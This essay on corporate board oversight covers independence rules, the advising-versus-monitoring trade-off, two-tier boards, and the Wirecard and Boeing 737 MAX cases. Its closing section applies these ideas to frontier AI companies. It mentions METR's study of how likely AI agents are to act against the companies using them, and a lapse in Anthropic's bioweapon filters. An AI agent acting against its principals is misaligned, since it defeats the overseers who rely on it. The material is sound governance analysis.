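A bank's home country explained 64% of the variation in board independence in 2006 and 48% in 2019, but only about 8% or 9% of the variation in banking experience. Ferreira and colleagues think regulation is the most likely reason, since only the rules on independence are strict. A regulator can easily check whether a director used to work for the bank, but has to judge whether a director has "appropriate knowledge".

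The supply of directors with banking experience also limits banks' choices. They hold more board seats than other directors, especially at banks, which suggests that they are in demand. Competition law keeps current bankers off the boards of direct competitors. Banks could have made up part of the shortage by appointing their own former executives, as Walker suggested, but those directors would not have counted towards the independence requirements.

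### Whether experienced directors oversee risk better

Lehman Brothers, HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank all had boards with little banking experience and got into serious trouble, but these cases are limited evidence that experience matters. If the typical bank has one outside director in seven with banking experience, most surviving banks also had inexperienced boards, and many failed banks would have them even if experience made no difference.

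Walker acknowledged that several of the banks in the worst trouble had substantial financial experience on their boards. He suspected that directors without it had taken too much comfort from having experienced colleagues. His advisers told him that research offered little guidance on what outside directors contribute to decisions. American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and lost more during it.

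Wang and colleagues' evidence that industry experts can be better monitors does not settle the matter, because their study excluded banks. It also concerned accounts and pay, which an expert can compare with industry norms. In the years before 2007, most large banks were making similar bets, so comparing one with the others would have reassured an expert.

The objection that former bankers share the industry's blind spots is serious. Walker expected experienced directors and executives to slip into comfortable agreement, so he proposed mixing them with people who had run large businesses in other industries. He also recommended that retired senior people from the industry help the regulator interview candidates for the boards of the largest banks. This would help screen out candidates who did not understand banking, but it could also favour those who thought about risk the way the interviewers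 did.

Experience is also less useful for the dangers that Walker wanted risk committees to look for. His example was a whole market in which money stops flowing, perhaps overnight. A director with thirty years in banking might never have seen that, and neither might the managers whose plans he was supposed to question.

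## Does separating advisers from monitors remove the conflict?

In Adams and Ferreira's theory, a chief executive withholds information from the board because the directors who advise her can also overrule her. Picking more experienced directors doesn't change that. Having different people advise and monitor her might, and a two-tier board seems to divide the jobs this way.

### The two-tier model

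Adams and Ferreira's two-tier model has the same chief executive and the same unusual decision as their sole-board model. The management board advises her but cannot overrule her. The supervisory board gives no advice but can try to take over the decision.

The chief executive tells the management board everything she knows, because she gets better advice and risks nothing. If she informs the supervisory board, it takes over the decision with probability *I*σε², where *I* is now the supervisory board's own independence. As before, she loses *b* − σε² if it takes over. She gets nothing in return for informing it, so she does so only if *b* is no larger than σε², meaning she cares at least as much about having the right cold store as about choosing it herself.

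In the frozen-food company's cold store example, σε² is 0.0159. The same chief executive would inform a fully independent sole board as long as *b* was below about 4.25. A sole board, unlike a supervisory board, can offer her advice in exchange for the information.

The CEO's decision whether to inform the supervisory board does not depend on how independent that board is. She either wants it to take control or she doesn't, and a tougher board only makes that more likely. Shareholders can therefore make the supervisory board fully independent without losing any information. But unless *b* is very small, the supervisory board knows the company's circumstances only when it finds them out itself, which happens with probability 1 − *c*. It therefore monitors more toughly than a friendly board but with less information.

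Which system is better for shareholders depends on *b* and *c*. Here are the results for the cold store, assuming that the supervisory board knows the market as well as a sole board would:

| Private benefits (*b*) | Most independent sole board she informs | Does she inform the supervisory board? | Better for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | any board | yes | no difference |
| 2 | any board | no | sole board |
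| 8.5 | 0.50 | no | two-tier if *c* is below 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.25 | no | two-tier if *c* is below 0.75 |

When *b* is 2, a fully independent sole board hears everything, so splitting it in two only makes the monitors worse informed. When *b* is 8.5, the best informed sole board is a friendly one, which always has the facts but is half as likely as a supervisory board to act on them. The supervisory board has the facts only some of the time. Advice is equally good either way, so the two-tier board is better if its monitors learn the company's circumstances on their own more than half the time.

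People the company could injure would make the same choice as shareholders here, because advice is secure under both systems and the only difference is how often an informed board steps in. The two groups would not agree on the choice between a friendly and an independent sole board.

### What happens if the two boards talk

Adams and Ferreira assume that the two boards do not share information. If the advisers passed everything the chief executive told them to the supervisory board, she would face the same choice as under a sole board. With *b* at 8.5 and a fully independent supervisory board, she would tell neither board anything, and the company would lose the advice as well.

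In the model, shareholders are better off with a few leaks than with none, because the supervisory board is informed more often and the chief executive still confides in her advisers. Confiding raises her payoff by 0.067 and a leak to a fully independent supervisory board lowers it by 0.135, so she keeps talking unless about half or more of what she says leaks. But it is hard to see how a company could hold leaks at the right level, and a chief executive who suspects that more is getting out will stop talking.

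The executives on real management boards have reasons to leak information, because the supervisory board appoints them and may one day promote them. They are in much the same position as the ambitious insiders in Raheja's model.

### How German law treats information

German law requires management to give the supervisory board the information that the model's chief executive would withhold. Nobody may sit on both the management board and the supervisory board, but under section 90 of the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965) the management board must report to the supervisory board on its plans at least once a year and on sales and the state of the business at least once a quarter. It must also report transactions that could greatly affect profits or cash early enough for the supervisory board to comment. The supervisory board or any one of its members can demand a report on the company's affairs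 at any time, although the report always goes to the whole board.

Section 111 lets the supervisory board inspect the company's books and assets, including its cash, and hire experts to do so. It also requires that certain types of transaction be subject to the supervisory board's consent. If the supervisory board refuses, the management board can ask the shareholders to approve the transaction, which takes a three-quarters majority. The supervisory board may not manage the company itself, so it could block the second cold store but not order a smaller one. The monitors in the model have more power because they can choose a different project.

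Germany's two-tier boards do not really separate advising from monitoring. Under the German Corporate Governance Code, the supervisory board both advises and supervises the management board, so a German chief executive may want its advice and have the same mixed feelings about informing it as an American one.

Employees also sit on many supervisory boards. *Corporate Governance in Germany* explains that boards with equal numbers of employee and shareholder representatives must have 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the size of the workforce. An employee from the frozen-food company's night shift would know about the switched-off alarm without a report from management. Employees on the board could therefore lower *c* in the model. But they might also want to protect colleagues' jobs, or might have switched off the alarm themselves.

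### What Wirecard's supervisory board could not see

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the DAX index of the country's largest listed companies in 2018. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of cash, supposedly held in trust accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency within days.

Wirecard's supervisory board always had the legal right to inspect the company's cash. The *Financial Times* published detailed allegations of accounting fraud in Asia in early 2019, and management denied them. The supervisory board had no audit committee until that year. In October 2019, after further reports in the newspaper, it hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit.

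KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the business Wirecard claimed to do through partner companies, partly because it had not received the documents it needed. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, then refused to approve the 2019 accounts after approving earlier ones for years.

A supervisory board can demand reports, but the people it is supposed to check write them. Inspection guards against false reports, and it eventually helped to expose Wirecard, but directors have to become suspicious before they use it. Wirecard's supervisory board waited until journalists raised suspicions, and the audit then took six months. A single board might have done no better, as Enron's showed. In 2021 Germany made audit committees compulsory at listed companies and required supervisory boards to include experts in both accounting and auditing.

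Wirecard involved alleged fraud by top managers, which is especially hard for a board to detect. The reporting duties probably work better where managers are merely reluctant to raise bad news, because omitting it from a compulsory report is riskier for them than not volunteering it.

### What companies choose when they have a choice

Some countries, including France since 1966, let companies choose either system. Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues (2014), in *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards*, related French companies' choices to their characteristics to see whether companies choose as Adams and Ferreira's model suggests they should.

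The results broadly fit the model. Companies that outsiders find hard to understand (a high *c* in the model) tended to have a single board, while those whose managers or owners could gain a lot personally from control tended to have two-tier boards. *Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe* (Gelter and Siems, 2026) reports that the French study also found single boards to be more common in high-tech industries and at companies that did more research, and less common in media and entertainment.

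*Lessons from The French Exception*, an earlier draft of the study, also reports that companies already well monitored by financial markets and institutions were less likely to have two boards. Companies seem to choose a supervisory board when other checks are weak.

Belot and colleagues also found that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after poor performance at companies with two-tier boards, a sign of stronger monitoring. By contrast, *Ownership structure and board characteristics as determinants of CEO turnover* reports that, among the largest French listed companies between 1994 and 2001, those with two-tier boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. Companies with large shareholders or high government ownership were also slow to dismiss, and such owners may have protected their chosen executives regardless of board structure. So it is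 not clear that separate supervisory boards are tougher in France.

Companies in other countries do not seem to choose mainly according to *b* and *c*. Gelter and Siems worked out the board structure of about 147,000 public companies in 14 European countries that allow a choice, most of them not listed on a stock exchange:

| Country | One board | Two-tier board |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 35,316 | 31 |
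| France | 14,962 | 93 |
| Czech Republic | 4,115 | 13,070 |
| Croatia | 20 | 635 |

Before companies could choose between one board and two, Denmark required one and Croatia required two. Most companies, including new ones, kept to the structure that was familiar in their country. Lawyers who give similar companies the same advice may reinforce the habit. Any difference in how easy Danish and Croatian companies are to run with one board is surely too small to explain the gap in their choices. The French companies in the table are also mostly unlisted, and their owners may have little use for a supervisory board because they manage the company themselves.

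Gelter and Siems cite research suggesting that some companies use a two-tier board to reduce the influence of employee representatives or of women on the board, because supervisory directors are further from management's decisions. The distance that makes the chief executive comfortable with her advisers in the model can therefore also be used to exclude unwelcome directors.

Evidence on performance is mixed, and all of it concerns finances or pay. In *Elective corporate governance* (2024), Gelter and Siems matched companies in nine countries with similar ones that had the other kind of board and found few significant differences in measures such as revenue and debt. Their 2026 review mentions one comparison across several European countries in which companies with a single board had a higher Tobin's Q, and another in which single boards were more likely to side with the chief executive and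 raise the chief executive's pay. One would expect these results if two-tier boards monitored better but gave worse advice or made decisions more slowly. However, the companies chose their board structure, so other differences between them could explain the results.

### Committees as a partial separation

A company with a single board can partly separate advising from monitoring by giving the monitoring to committees of outside directors. American companies have to do this for audits, pay and nominations.

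Board committees don't separate advisers from monitors, because the outside directors who question the chief executive in the audit committee also advise her on the full board. She knows that whatever she tells the full board also reaches the audit committee, so in Adams and Ferreira's model she has no more reason to share information than before. Committees do lead outside directors to spend more of their time without any insider in the room.

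Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021), in *Death by committee?*, found that the share of all director meetings held in committees made up entirely of outside directors rose from 25% in 1996 to 45% in 2010. According to an earlier draft (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2016), they used a program that analysed the grammar of companies' annual statements to shareholders to extract the number of times each board and committee had met, giving more than 30,000 yearly observations. The sample excluded banks, other financial firms and utilities.

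The draft's measure is the share of each director's meetings that were in all-independent committees, averaged across the board. Suppose the frozen-food company's board has two insiders and six independent directors and meets eight times a year. Three of the independent directors form the audit committee, and the other three form a committee for pay and nominations. If the audit committee goes from four meetings a year to ten and the other committee from three to six, the average rises from 23% to 37%, although the full board still meets eight times.

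Total committee meetings at the average company rose from about 11 a year to about 20 around the reforms of 2002 and 2003. The increase was almost as large at companies that already had independent boards and committees as at those that had to create them. The reforms therefore seem to have changed how boards worked even at companies that already complied, which is a problem for studies, such as Tosun's, that use those companies as an unaffected comparison group.

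To test whether outside directors became less informed, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin studied directors' purchases of their own company's shares, since investors should react more to a purchase by a better-informed director. In the draft, where the share of meetings held in such committees was one standard deviation higher, share prices rose 0.36 percentage points less in the two days after an outside director reported a purchase and 0.57 points more after an insider did. Outside directors' purchases also did worse over the following six months.

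This is better evidence of what directors know than Adams's Swedish survey, because it doesn't rely on directors noticing what they have not heard. However, it covers only directors who bought shares. The two-day test also starts in July 2003, after the reforms began, because directors could previously report trades weeks late. The test therefore mostly compares companies that used committees more with companies that used them less, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

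The cost to companies is less certain. In the draft, the estimated fall in Tobin's Q from the rise in committee work after the reforms was 4.1%. In their summary of the published study, Adams and colleagues put the fall at 2.49% when they measured committee work by meetings and at 0.45% when they measured it by the responsibilities companies listed for each committee. For a company with a market value of $150 million, the published estimates come to a loss of about $3.7 million or $0.7 million. Share prices also reacted less well to acquisitions by companies that used these committees more.

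Boards meet more often when a company does badly, which could make committee work look harmful. The draft tries to correct for this by using directors' earlier experience on other boards to predict how much a board would delegate. That works only if such experience has no other link to the company's value, but directors used to heavy committee work may come from and be drawn to particular kinds of company. I trust the direction of the result more than any of the three figures. None of the tests measures fraud or safety, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the same reforms may have reduced corporate failures.

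Adams and colleagues attribute the loss of information to the difference between committee members and guests. Suppose the frozen-food company sets up a safety committee of outside directors and invites the head of operations to its meetings. As a member, she would share responsibility for its decisions and could argue openly for her view. As a guest without a vote, she can influence the outcome only through what she tells the committee, so she has more reason to be selective.

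The draft mentions another arrangement, in which the whole board would discuss the matter but only the outside directors' votes would count. The outside directors would then control the decision, as they do in a committee, but the insiders would be there for the discussion.

Putting insiders on powerful committees may not solve the problem either. Some boards have an executive committee with broad powers to act for the board. *Board executive committees, board decisions, and firm value* (2019) reports that companies with these committees have lower market values, and that the committees have become much rarer.

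### Scientific advisory boards

Many biotechnology companies separate advice from monitoring more completely than a two-tier board does. They set up a scientific advisory board, a panel of outside scientists, often professors, who meet a few times a year to comment on the company's research. The panel is not part of the board of directors, and its members cannot vote on the company's decisions or dismiss anyone. They usually report to the chief executive or the head of research.

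Such a panel is close to the advising board in Adams and Ferreira's model. The frozen-food company's head of research has little to fear from a panel of food scientists, so she can tell them about the failed trials and the small peas. They may quickly see that the process will not work on larger vegetables, but the directors will not find out unless she or the chief executive tells them.

If the panel reported to the directors instead, the head of research would have the same reason to be careful with the scientists as with the board. The panel also sees only what managers show it. Its members typically sign confidentiality agreements, and many receive shares or share options, so they stand to lose money if the company's research looks bad.

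Managers also decide whether and when to set up a panel. Theranos, an American blood-testing company, had a board made up largely of former politicians, officials and military officers. It announced a panel of laboratory experts in April 2016, when regulators were already investigating the company and six months after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Theranos's own technology performed only a small share of its tests.

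When managers ignore a scientific advisory board, usually nothing visible happens. The scientists can resign, but their agreements may stop them from explaining why, and outsiders rarely learn what they advised. This secrecy also makes it hard for researchers to measure whether such panels help.

Advisers who work in public have more influence, even without the power to decide. In November 2020, eleven outside experts advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, and none voted that the evidence showed it worked. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three of the experts resigned and explained why. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, later restricted payment for the drug mostly to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen eventually stopped selling it. Because the experts had given their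 views in public, doctors and insurers knew what they thought of the evidence.

Clinical trials have another kind of advisory body, the independent data monitoring committee. While a large trial is running, the committee can see which patients are getting the drug and which the placebo, information the company usually does not have. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming patients. In September 2004 the committee for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx recommended stopping because patients taking the drug were having more heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew Vioxx from sale within weeks.

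The committee could only make a recommendation, but it did not get its information through Merck's managers, and the company would have found it very hard to defend continuing against its advice. The committee also watched only one trial and had no say over Vioxx's sale to the public. Doctors had been raising concerns about Vioxx and heart attacks since 2000, when an earlier trial found more heart attacks among people taking the drug.

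## Can independent directors get information without relying on the chief executive?

Most of the theories imply that independence is more valuable when outside directors can easily learn about the company. A company whose outside directors know too little could therefore make it easier for them to learn instead of appointing more insiders.

In the made-up example of two outside directors and the second cold store, outsider control was better for shareholders as long as studying cost each director less than about $3,060. Suppose it costs $4,000 because the directors have to work out the company's position from management's slides. Outsider control then costs shareholders an expected $5.1 million, compared with $3 million under insider control. If a clear account from the head of internal audit of how the existing store performs reduces the cost of studying to $2,500, the expected loss under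 outsider control falls to $2 million, making it the better choice.

### Whether forced independence makes companies more open

Duchin and colleagues took as given how hard it is for outsiders to get information about a company. Armstrong and colleagues asked whether this changes when the board's membership changes. They used the stock exchanges' 2003 requirement for a majority of independent directors, and compared 543 companies that fell short of it in 2000 with 1,396 that already complied. By 2004, the average share of independent directors had risen from 40% to 58% in the first group, but only from 72% to 74% in the second.

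They used Duchin and colleagues' two-step method, predicting each company's change in board independence from the smallest number of independent directors it had to add. A board of five with two independent directors needed one more, or 20% of its seats. A board of twenty with eight needed three more, or 15%.

Their main measure came from share trading. Dealers sell shares for slightly more than they pay, and part of the gap protects them against customers who know something about the company that the dealers don't. Researchers can estimate this part from how far unexpected orders move the price. It shrank by about 6.3% when the proportion of independent directors rose by 18 percentage points, the typical increase. If it was 10 cents a share at the frozen-food company, it would have dropped to about 9.4 cents.

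Managers also forecast their companies' earnings more often and more precisely, and more analysts followed the companies. The quality of the accounts, the number of shareholders and the fees paid to auditors did not change significantly.

Many other rules changed in these years, so Armstrong and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the board requirement. Companies with a majority shareholder were exempt from it but still had to obey the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The researchers paired 328 of these companies with similar ones that had to comply with both. The protective part of the spread fell more, and the number of analysts rose more, at the companies that had to change their boards.

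On most of the measures, more than half of the improvement had happened by 2002, before the requirement was final. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that some companies had to become more transparent before good outsiders would agree to join. But an early improvement would also appear if the two groups were already following different trends, which is Atanasov and Black's main complaint about studies that use these reforms.

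If the result holds, it weakens the idea that some companies are too hard for outsiders to understand. Duchin and colleagues' index of information cost has three measures, including the number of analysts and the disagreement among them, which fell slightly. Appointing outsiders thus seems to lower the information cost that is supposed to show whether appointing them is wise. But a 6% improvement is modest and would not make a hard-to-follow company easy to follow.

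Managers could still resist. Forecasts became more precise mainly where insiders owned less than 20% of the shares and where fewer of the directors had been appointed during the chief executive's tenure. This gives some support to Adams and Ferreira's view that a chief executive who dislikes interference will withhold information, at least if she is secure enough to do so.

All these measures concern what investors know. Armstrong and colleagues argue that public information also helps directors, because regulators, auditors and analysts check it, and because a public forecast makes the private budget behind it more believable. Their argument is reasonable for earnings, but companies do not publish forecasts of safety problems, such as how often someone will switch off an alarm.

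### What directors ask for

Directors can also ask for more information. The best evidence on how often they do comes from Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, who read a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered 2,459 decisions and updates and recorded what each person at the meeting said.

On average, boards asked for further information on 8% of issues, but the share ranged from 1% at one company to 21% at another. They asked most often about audits, contracts and staff, and less often about the business itself. In 63% of meetings, directors asked for information, took an initiative or voted at least partly against the chief executive. Only 2.5% of votes were at least partly against the chief executive. The study's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but in the study itself that is the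 share of votes that were not unanimous.

Two of the companies wanted to retire many employees early, at great expense. At the first, a director asked about the cost, and the chief executive gave a single figure without explaining what it included. The board approved the plan almost at once. At the second, the chief executive gave a detailed breakdown, but the directors also asked which employees would qualify and what kinds of people would replace them. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after getting the answers. Both boards had the same right to information, but the second used it more fully.

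Asking for information is harder when the chief executive takes it as an attack. When one board wanted large cuts to the annual budget, the chief executive replied that this came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors gave way.

The minutes do not record private conversations, where directors may ask their most awkward questions. They also do not always show whether directors got what they asked for. Directors of these companies earned only $185 to $350 a meeting and owed their seats to government ministers, so directors elsewhere may have stronger reasons to press for information.

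### Channels that go around management

Internal audit is the most established way for directors to get bad news without the consent of the person it embarrasses. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at WorldCom, found that the company was recording ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Her boss, finance chief Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the work. She went to the chairman of the audit committee instead, and within weeks the company dismissed Sullivan and announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion.

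The channel worked because Cooper was willing to go over her boss's head and her team had looked in the right place. Internal auditors cannot check everything, so whoever approves their annual plan decides much of what the board will hear. If management can cut the audit of the cold stores to save money, the auditors will have no findings about them to report, even with a direct line to the directors.

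Risk officers are not independent sources of information if the chief executive can remove them. Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, told a parliamentary committee that the chief executive had dismissed him after he warned that the bank's sales culture was outrunning its controls. HBOS replied that an outside investigation had found no substance in his claims. Whoever was right, his dismissal may have discouraged his colleagues from raising concerns. This is the argument for Walker's recommendation that only the board should be able to remove a chief risk officer.

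In the Israeli companies, the law kept the chief executive off the board, yet he attended virtually every meeting. Directors who meet without executives can discover that they share a doubt, but they cannot learn facts that none of them has. Such a meeting is more valuable if they invite the head of internal audit or the safety manager to join them without her boss.

Direct access to staff would let an outside director call, for example, the night-shift supervisor at a cold-storage warehouse. This works only if the director knows that the supervisor is the right person to ask and the supervisor believes he will not lose his job for answering honestly. Managers can also fairly object that employees who take instructions from directors soon have two bosses. Allowing directors to ask staff any question but not to give them instructions would address this objection and keep most of the benefit.

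Site visits help directors learn about things they can see. China's securities regulator has required independent directors to work on site at least fifteen days a year since 2023. The closest good evidence is a 2016 study of stock analysts by Qiang Cheng, Fei Du, Xin Wang and Yutao Wang. It found that analysts who visited Chinese companies improved their earnings forecasts more than analysts who did not, and that the gain was larger at manufacturers, where there is more to see. The study did not measure safety or oversight.

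Directors, unlike analysts, can visit unannounced. The frozen-food company's alarm would be on during a planned afternoon visit, and a director would have to arrive at three in the morning to find it off. Even an unannounced tour would not reveal faults in software or paperwork.

If written reports are compulsory, directors can see when one is missing. At one of the Israeli companies, the chief executive regularly gave the board operating figures. He stopped reporting them as they got worse, and many months passed before the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job. The missing figures should have alarmed them sooner than bad figures would have. The board would probably still have received the figures if someone other than the chief executive had been responsible for sending them.

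Whistleblower lines can give directors information that no report covers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of listed companies to let employees complain confidentially and anonymously about accounting and auditing, but the requirement does not cover other concerns, such as a night-shift worker's worry about an alarm.

The number of complaints is hard to interpret, because few complaints may mean that nothing is wrong or that employees do not trust the reporting system. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the records of internal reporting systems at more than a thousand American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines.

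### What Boeing's directors heard about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, placed further forward, which tended to push the plane's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software to push the nose back down, and pilots knew little about it. The software relied on a single sensor, and false readings from that sensor caused it to force two planes into the ground, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

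Boeing's shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. Under Delaware law, such a claim succeeds only if the directors acted in bad faith, for example by making no attempt to set up a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring a serious warning. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim against the directors go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). At that stage the judge had to accept the shareholders' account of the facts, which drew on the board's own papers.

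According to that account, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety before the crashes, and the board set aside no regular time for it. The audit committee dealt with risk but focused on financial matters. Management had no duty to report on safety at set times, and what it chose to report was mostly favourable or about business strategy. Employees had no way to send safety complaints to the directors. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, also chaired the board.

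People inside the company knew more than the board did. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software switched on wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, whom a jury later acquitted of fraud, messaged a colleague that the software was running wild in the simulator and that he had unknowingly misled regulators about it. The court concluded that management had seen warning signs that never reached the board.

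After the Lion Air crash, the directors' information came from Muilenburg and the newspapers. He first wrote to them about a week later. In mid-November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software, and Muilenburg assured the directors that the plane was safe. They first discussed the crash together on an optional call, more than three weeks after it happened. In February 2019 the board decided to put off any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished. The second plane crashed in March, and the board did not set up a committee to look at how Boeing designed and built its planes until April.

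The directors publicly described a much more active board. JD Supra quotes the court's conclusion that "The Board publicly lied about if and how it monitored the 737 MAX's safety." In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the court had seen only part of the record, without the complete transcripts of interviews with fellow director David Calhoun. The two sides settled soon afterwards, so neither account was tested at trial.

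### What a direct channel would have changed

Before the first crash, a direct channel to the board might have changed little. This was one of the plane's many systems, and Boeing's analysis did not rate a fault in it as likely to be disastrous. A safety officer who reported to the board would probably have passed on that analysis. To do better, the officer would have needed to hear about the simulator test and realize that it contradicted the official assumption that pilots would react within a few seconds.

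A whistleblower line could also have brought directors a warning about production rather than software. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He wrote to Muilenburg after the first crash. His concerns were serious, but the main cause of the crashes was the design of the software, and directors who heard from him might have slowed the factory without fixing the software.

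The case for a direct channel is much stronger after the Lion Air crash, because the directors then knew which system to ask about and had more than four months before the second crash. In December 2018, staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the software could cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A board with its own safety officer could have asked for a similar estimate and compared it with Muilenburg's assurances.

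But the directors could also have ordered an independent investigation in November, and they did not. Investors quoted by Fortune (2021) complained that the board sought more oversight of safety only after the second crash. Better information would have made it harder for the directors to wait, but they would still have had to be willing to ground Boeing's most important product.

### What the new channels missed

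In the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to most of the arrangements that governance experts recommend. Another accident soon followed in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet and eight people had minor injuries. The accident led Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, to describe how the arrangements worked in practice.

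| | Before the 2018 crash | Before the 2024 accident |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for airplane safety | None | Met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular time | Discussed at every meeting |
| Chief safety officer | No regular reports to the board | Reported to the board twice a year |
| Employees' concerns | No channel to the board | Regular updates on a confidential "Speak Up" programme |
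| First discussion after the accident | Optional call more than three weeks later | Safety committee met within a day |

The panel came off because four bolts were missing. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the plane's body with faulty rivets, and Boeing workers removed the bolts to reach the rivets. Nobody on the job that day had experience with these panels. The workers closed the panel without putting the bolts back and didn't record that they had opened it, so no inspector knew to check.

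Management had told Boeing's directors that the workforce was inexperienced, that Spirit's parts often needed repair, and that employees were wrongly certifying steps as complete. According to a 2023 report, efforts to fix the certification problem had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew workers were failing to record the removal of parts. The board's papers mentioned that the FAA had sent Boeing formal notices, but the shareholders could not establish that the papers described what the notices were about.

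All of these reports came from management, even though they went to a committee of independent directors. They summarized categories, trends and plans for improvement, and such summaries leave out the particular fact that would prompt someone to act. The frozen-food company's directors could receive a monthly chart of failed alarm tests and still not know about the night shift, because an alarm that is switched off does not fail a test.

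Speak Up, the channel for employees, did not fill the gap. A report to the safety committee in December 2023 showed that employees had used it less that year than the year before, which could have meant fewer problems or less trust. The shareholders collected several employees' accounts of retaliation for raising concerns, but did not claim that the board had known of them. Members of the safety committee joined an inspection of the factory on 18 January, thirteen days after the accident. An earlier visit is unlikely to have caught four missing bolts, but directors who talked to mechanics might have heard that people opened panels without recording it.

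More reports can also make an important one harder to find. The shareholders' complaint described warnings in the board's papers over ninety-five pages, and the directors' lawyers replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The lawyers were making a legal argument, but directors who read that many warnings also have trouble picking out the serious ones.

Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, dismissed the claim in August 2026 because the directors had been attentive and had seen nothing that called so clearly for action that ignoring it would have been bad faith. *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, calls the decision one of the most detailed descriptions a Delaware court has given of adequate oversight of a critical risk. Adequate here means that the directors tried in good faith. When the FAA audited Boeing and Spirit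 after the accident, it identified ninety-seven alleged breaches of its requirements.

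## Why is frontier AI research hard for outside directors to understand?

Boeing's directors might have learned from mechanics what management's summaries left out. Directors of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, similarly depend on employees for information that management omits. But they also need answers that no employee has, such as why a model behaves as it does or whether a test would reveal that it is dangerous.

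Hidden knowledge is what insiders know and outside directors do not, such as the switched-off alarm at the frozen-food company. Shared ignorance is what neither group knows, such as whether the company's new freezing process will work in a full-sized factory.

### Why a friendly board helps only with hidden knowledge

Even a chief executive who trusts her board can tell it only what she knows. Suppose an unpredictable change in energy prices will shift the right amount to spend on the second cold store by $10 million, up or down. In Adams and Ferreira's model, this raises the chief executive's typical error from $13 million to $16 million with the board's advice, and from $29 million to $31 million without it. But the advice reduces the squared error by as much as before, and she loses as much as before if the board takes over the decision, so she is willing to inform the same boards. Uncertainty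 that neither she nor the board can resolve therefore makes decisions worse under every board, but gives shareholders no reason to choose a friendlier one.

The model treats spending too much and spending too little as equally bad. But releasing a dangerous AI system can do far more harm than delaying a safe one, so directors' ignorance is a reason for caution, and the board has to be willing to insist on it. A demanding board may also become better informed. In Gregor and Michaeli's 2024 model, a very cautious board forces the chief executive to set a stricter test.

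Some facts are in between, because the company could easily find them out but nobody has looked. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its filters against bioweapons requests. The gap lasted eleven months, and according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed it earlier. Someone assigned to check whether the filters were on would have helped where a friendly board would not, because the chief executive did not know about the gap and so could not have told the directors.

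| What directors need to know | Who knows it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI system has already caused an incident | Some employees | A chief executive who trusts the board, or a direct channel to staff |
| Whether a safeguard is switched on | Perhaps nobody, but the answer is in the records | An audit |
| Whether a model that passes its tests would behave the same way elsewhere | Nobody | Better research, and caution in the meantime |

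### What insiders learn first

AI companies use their strongest models themselves before they sell them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had in July 2026, including an unreleased one called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5 model. Customers, journalists and outside researchers often discover a product's faults, but they cannot examine an unreleased model. Directors who wait for outsiders to raise suspicions, as Wirecard's supervisory board did, will hear nothing while only the company is using the model.

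AI companies already use their own models extensively. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wanted to know how likely AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, were to act against the wishes of the companies using them. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that agents were doing significant engineering work inside the companies. It considered periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising than reviews of single models at their public release. A board that discusses safety only before each product launch can likewise miss risks from internal use, because by then the model may have been at work inside the company for months.

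Company rules do not always cover a model's internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that an Anthropic safety framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* does describe a review before internal deployment, so a director there could ask to see the results.

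Secrecy keeps much of the research from outsiders. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A company has less reason to keep such evidence from its own directors, but every extra person who knows a trade secret could leak it. People who understand the field well also often have ties to competitors.

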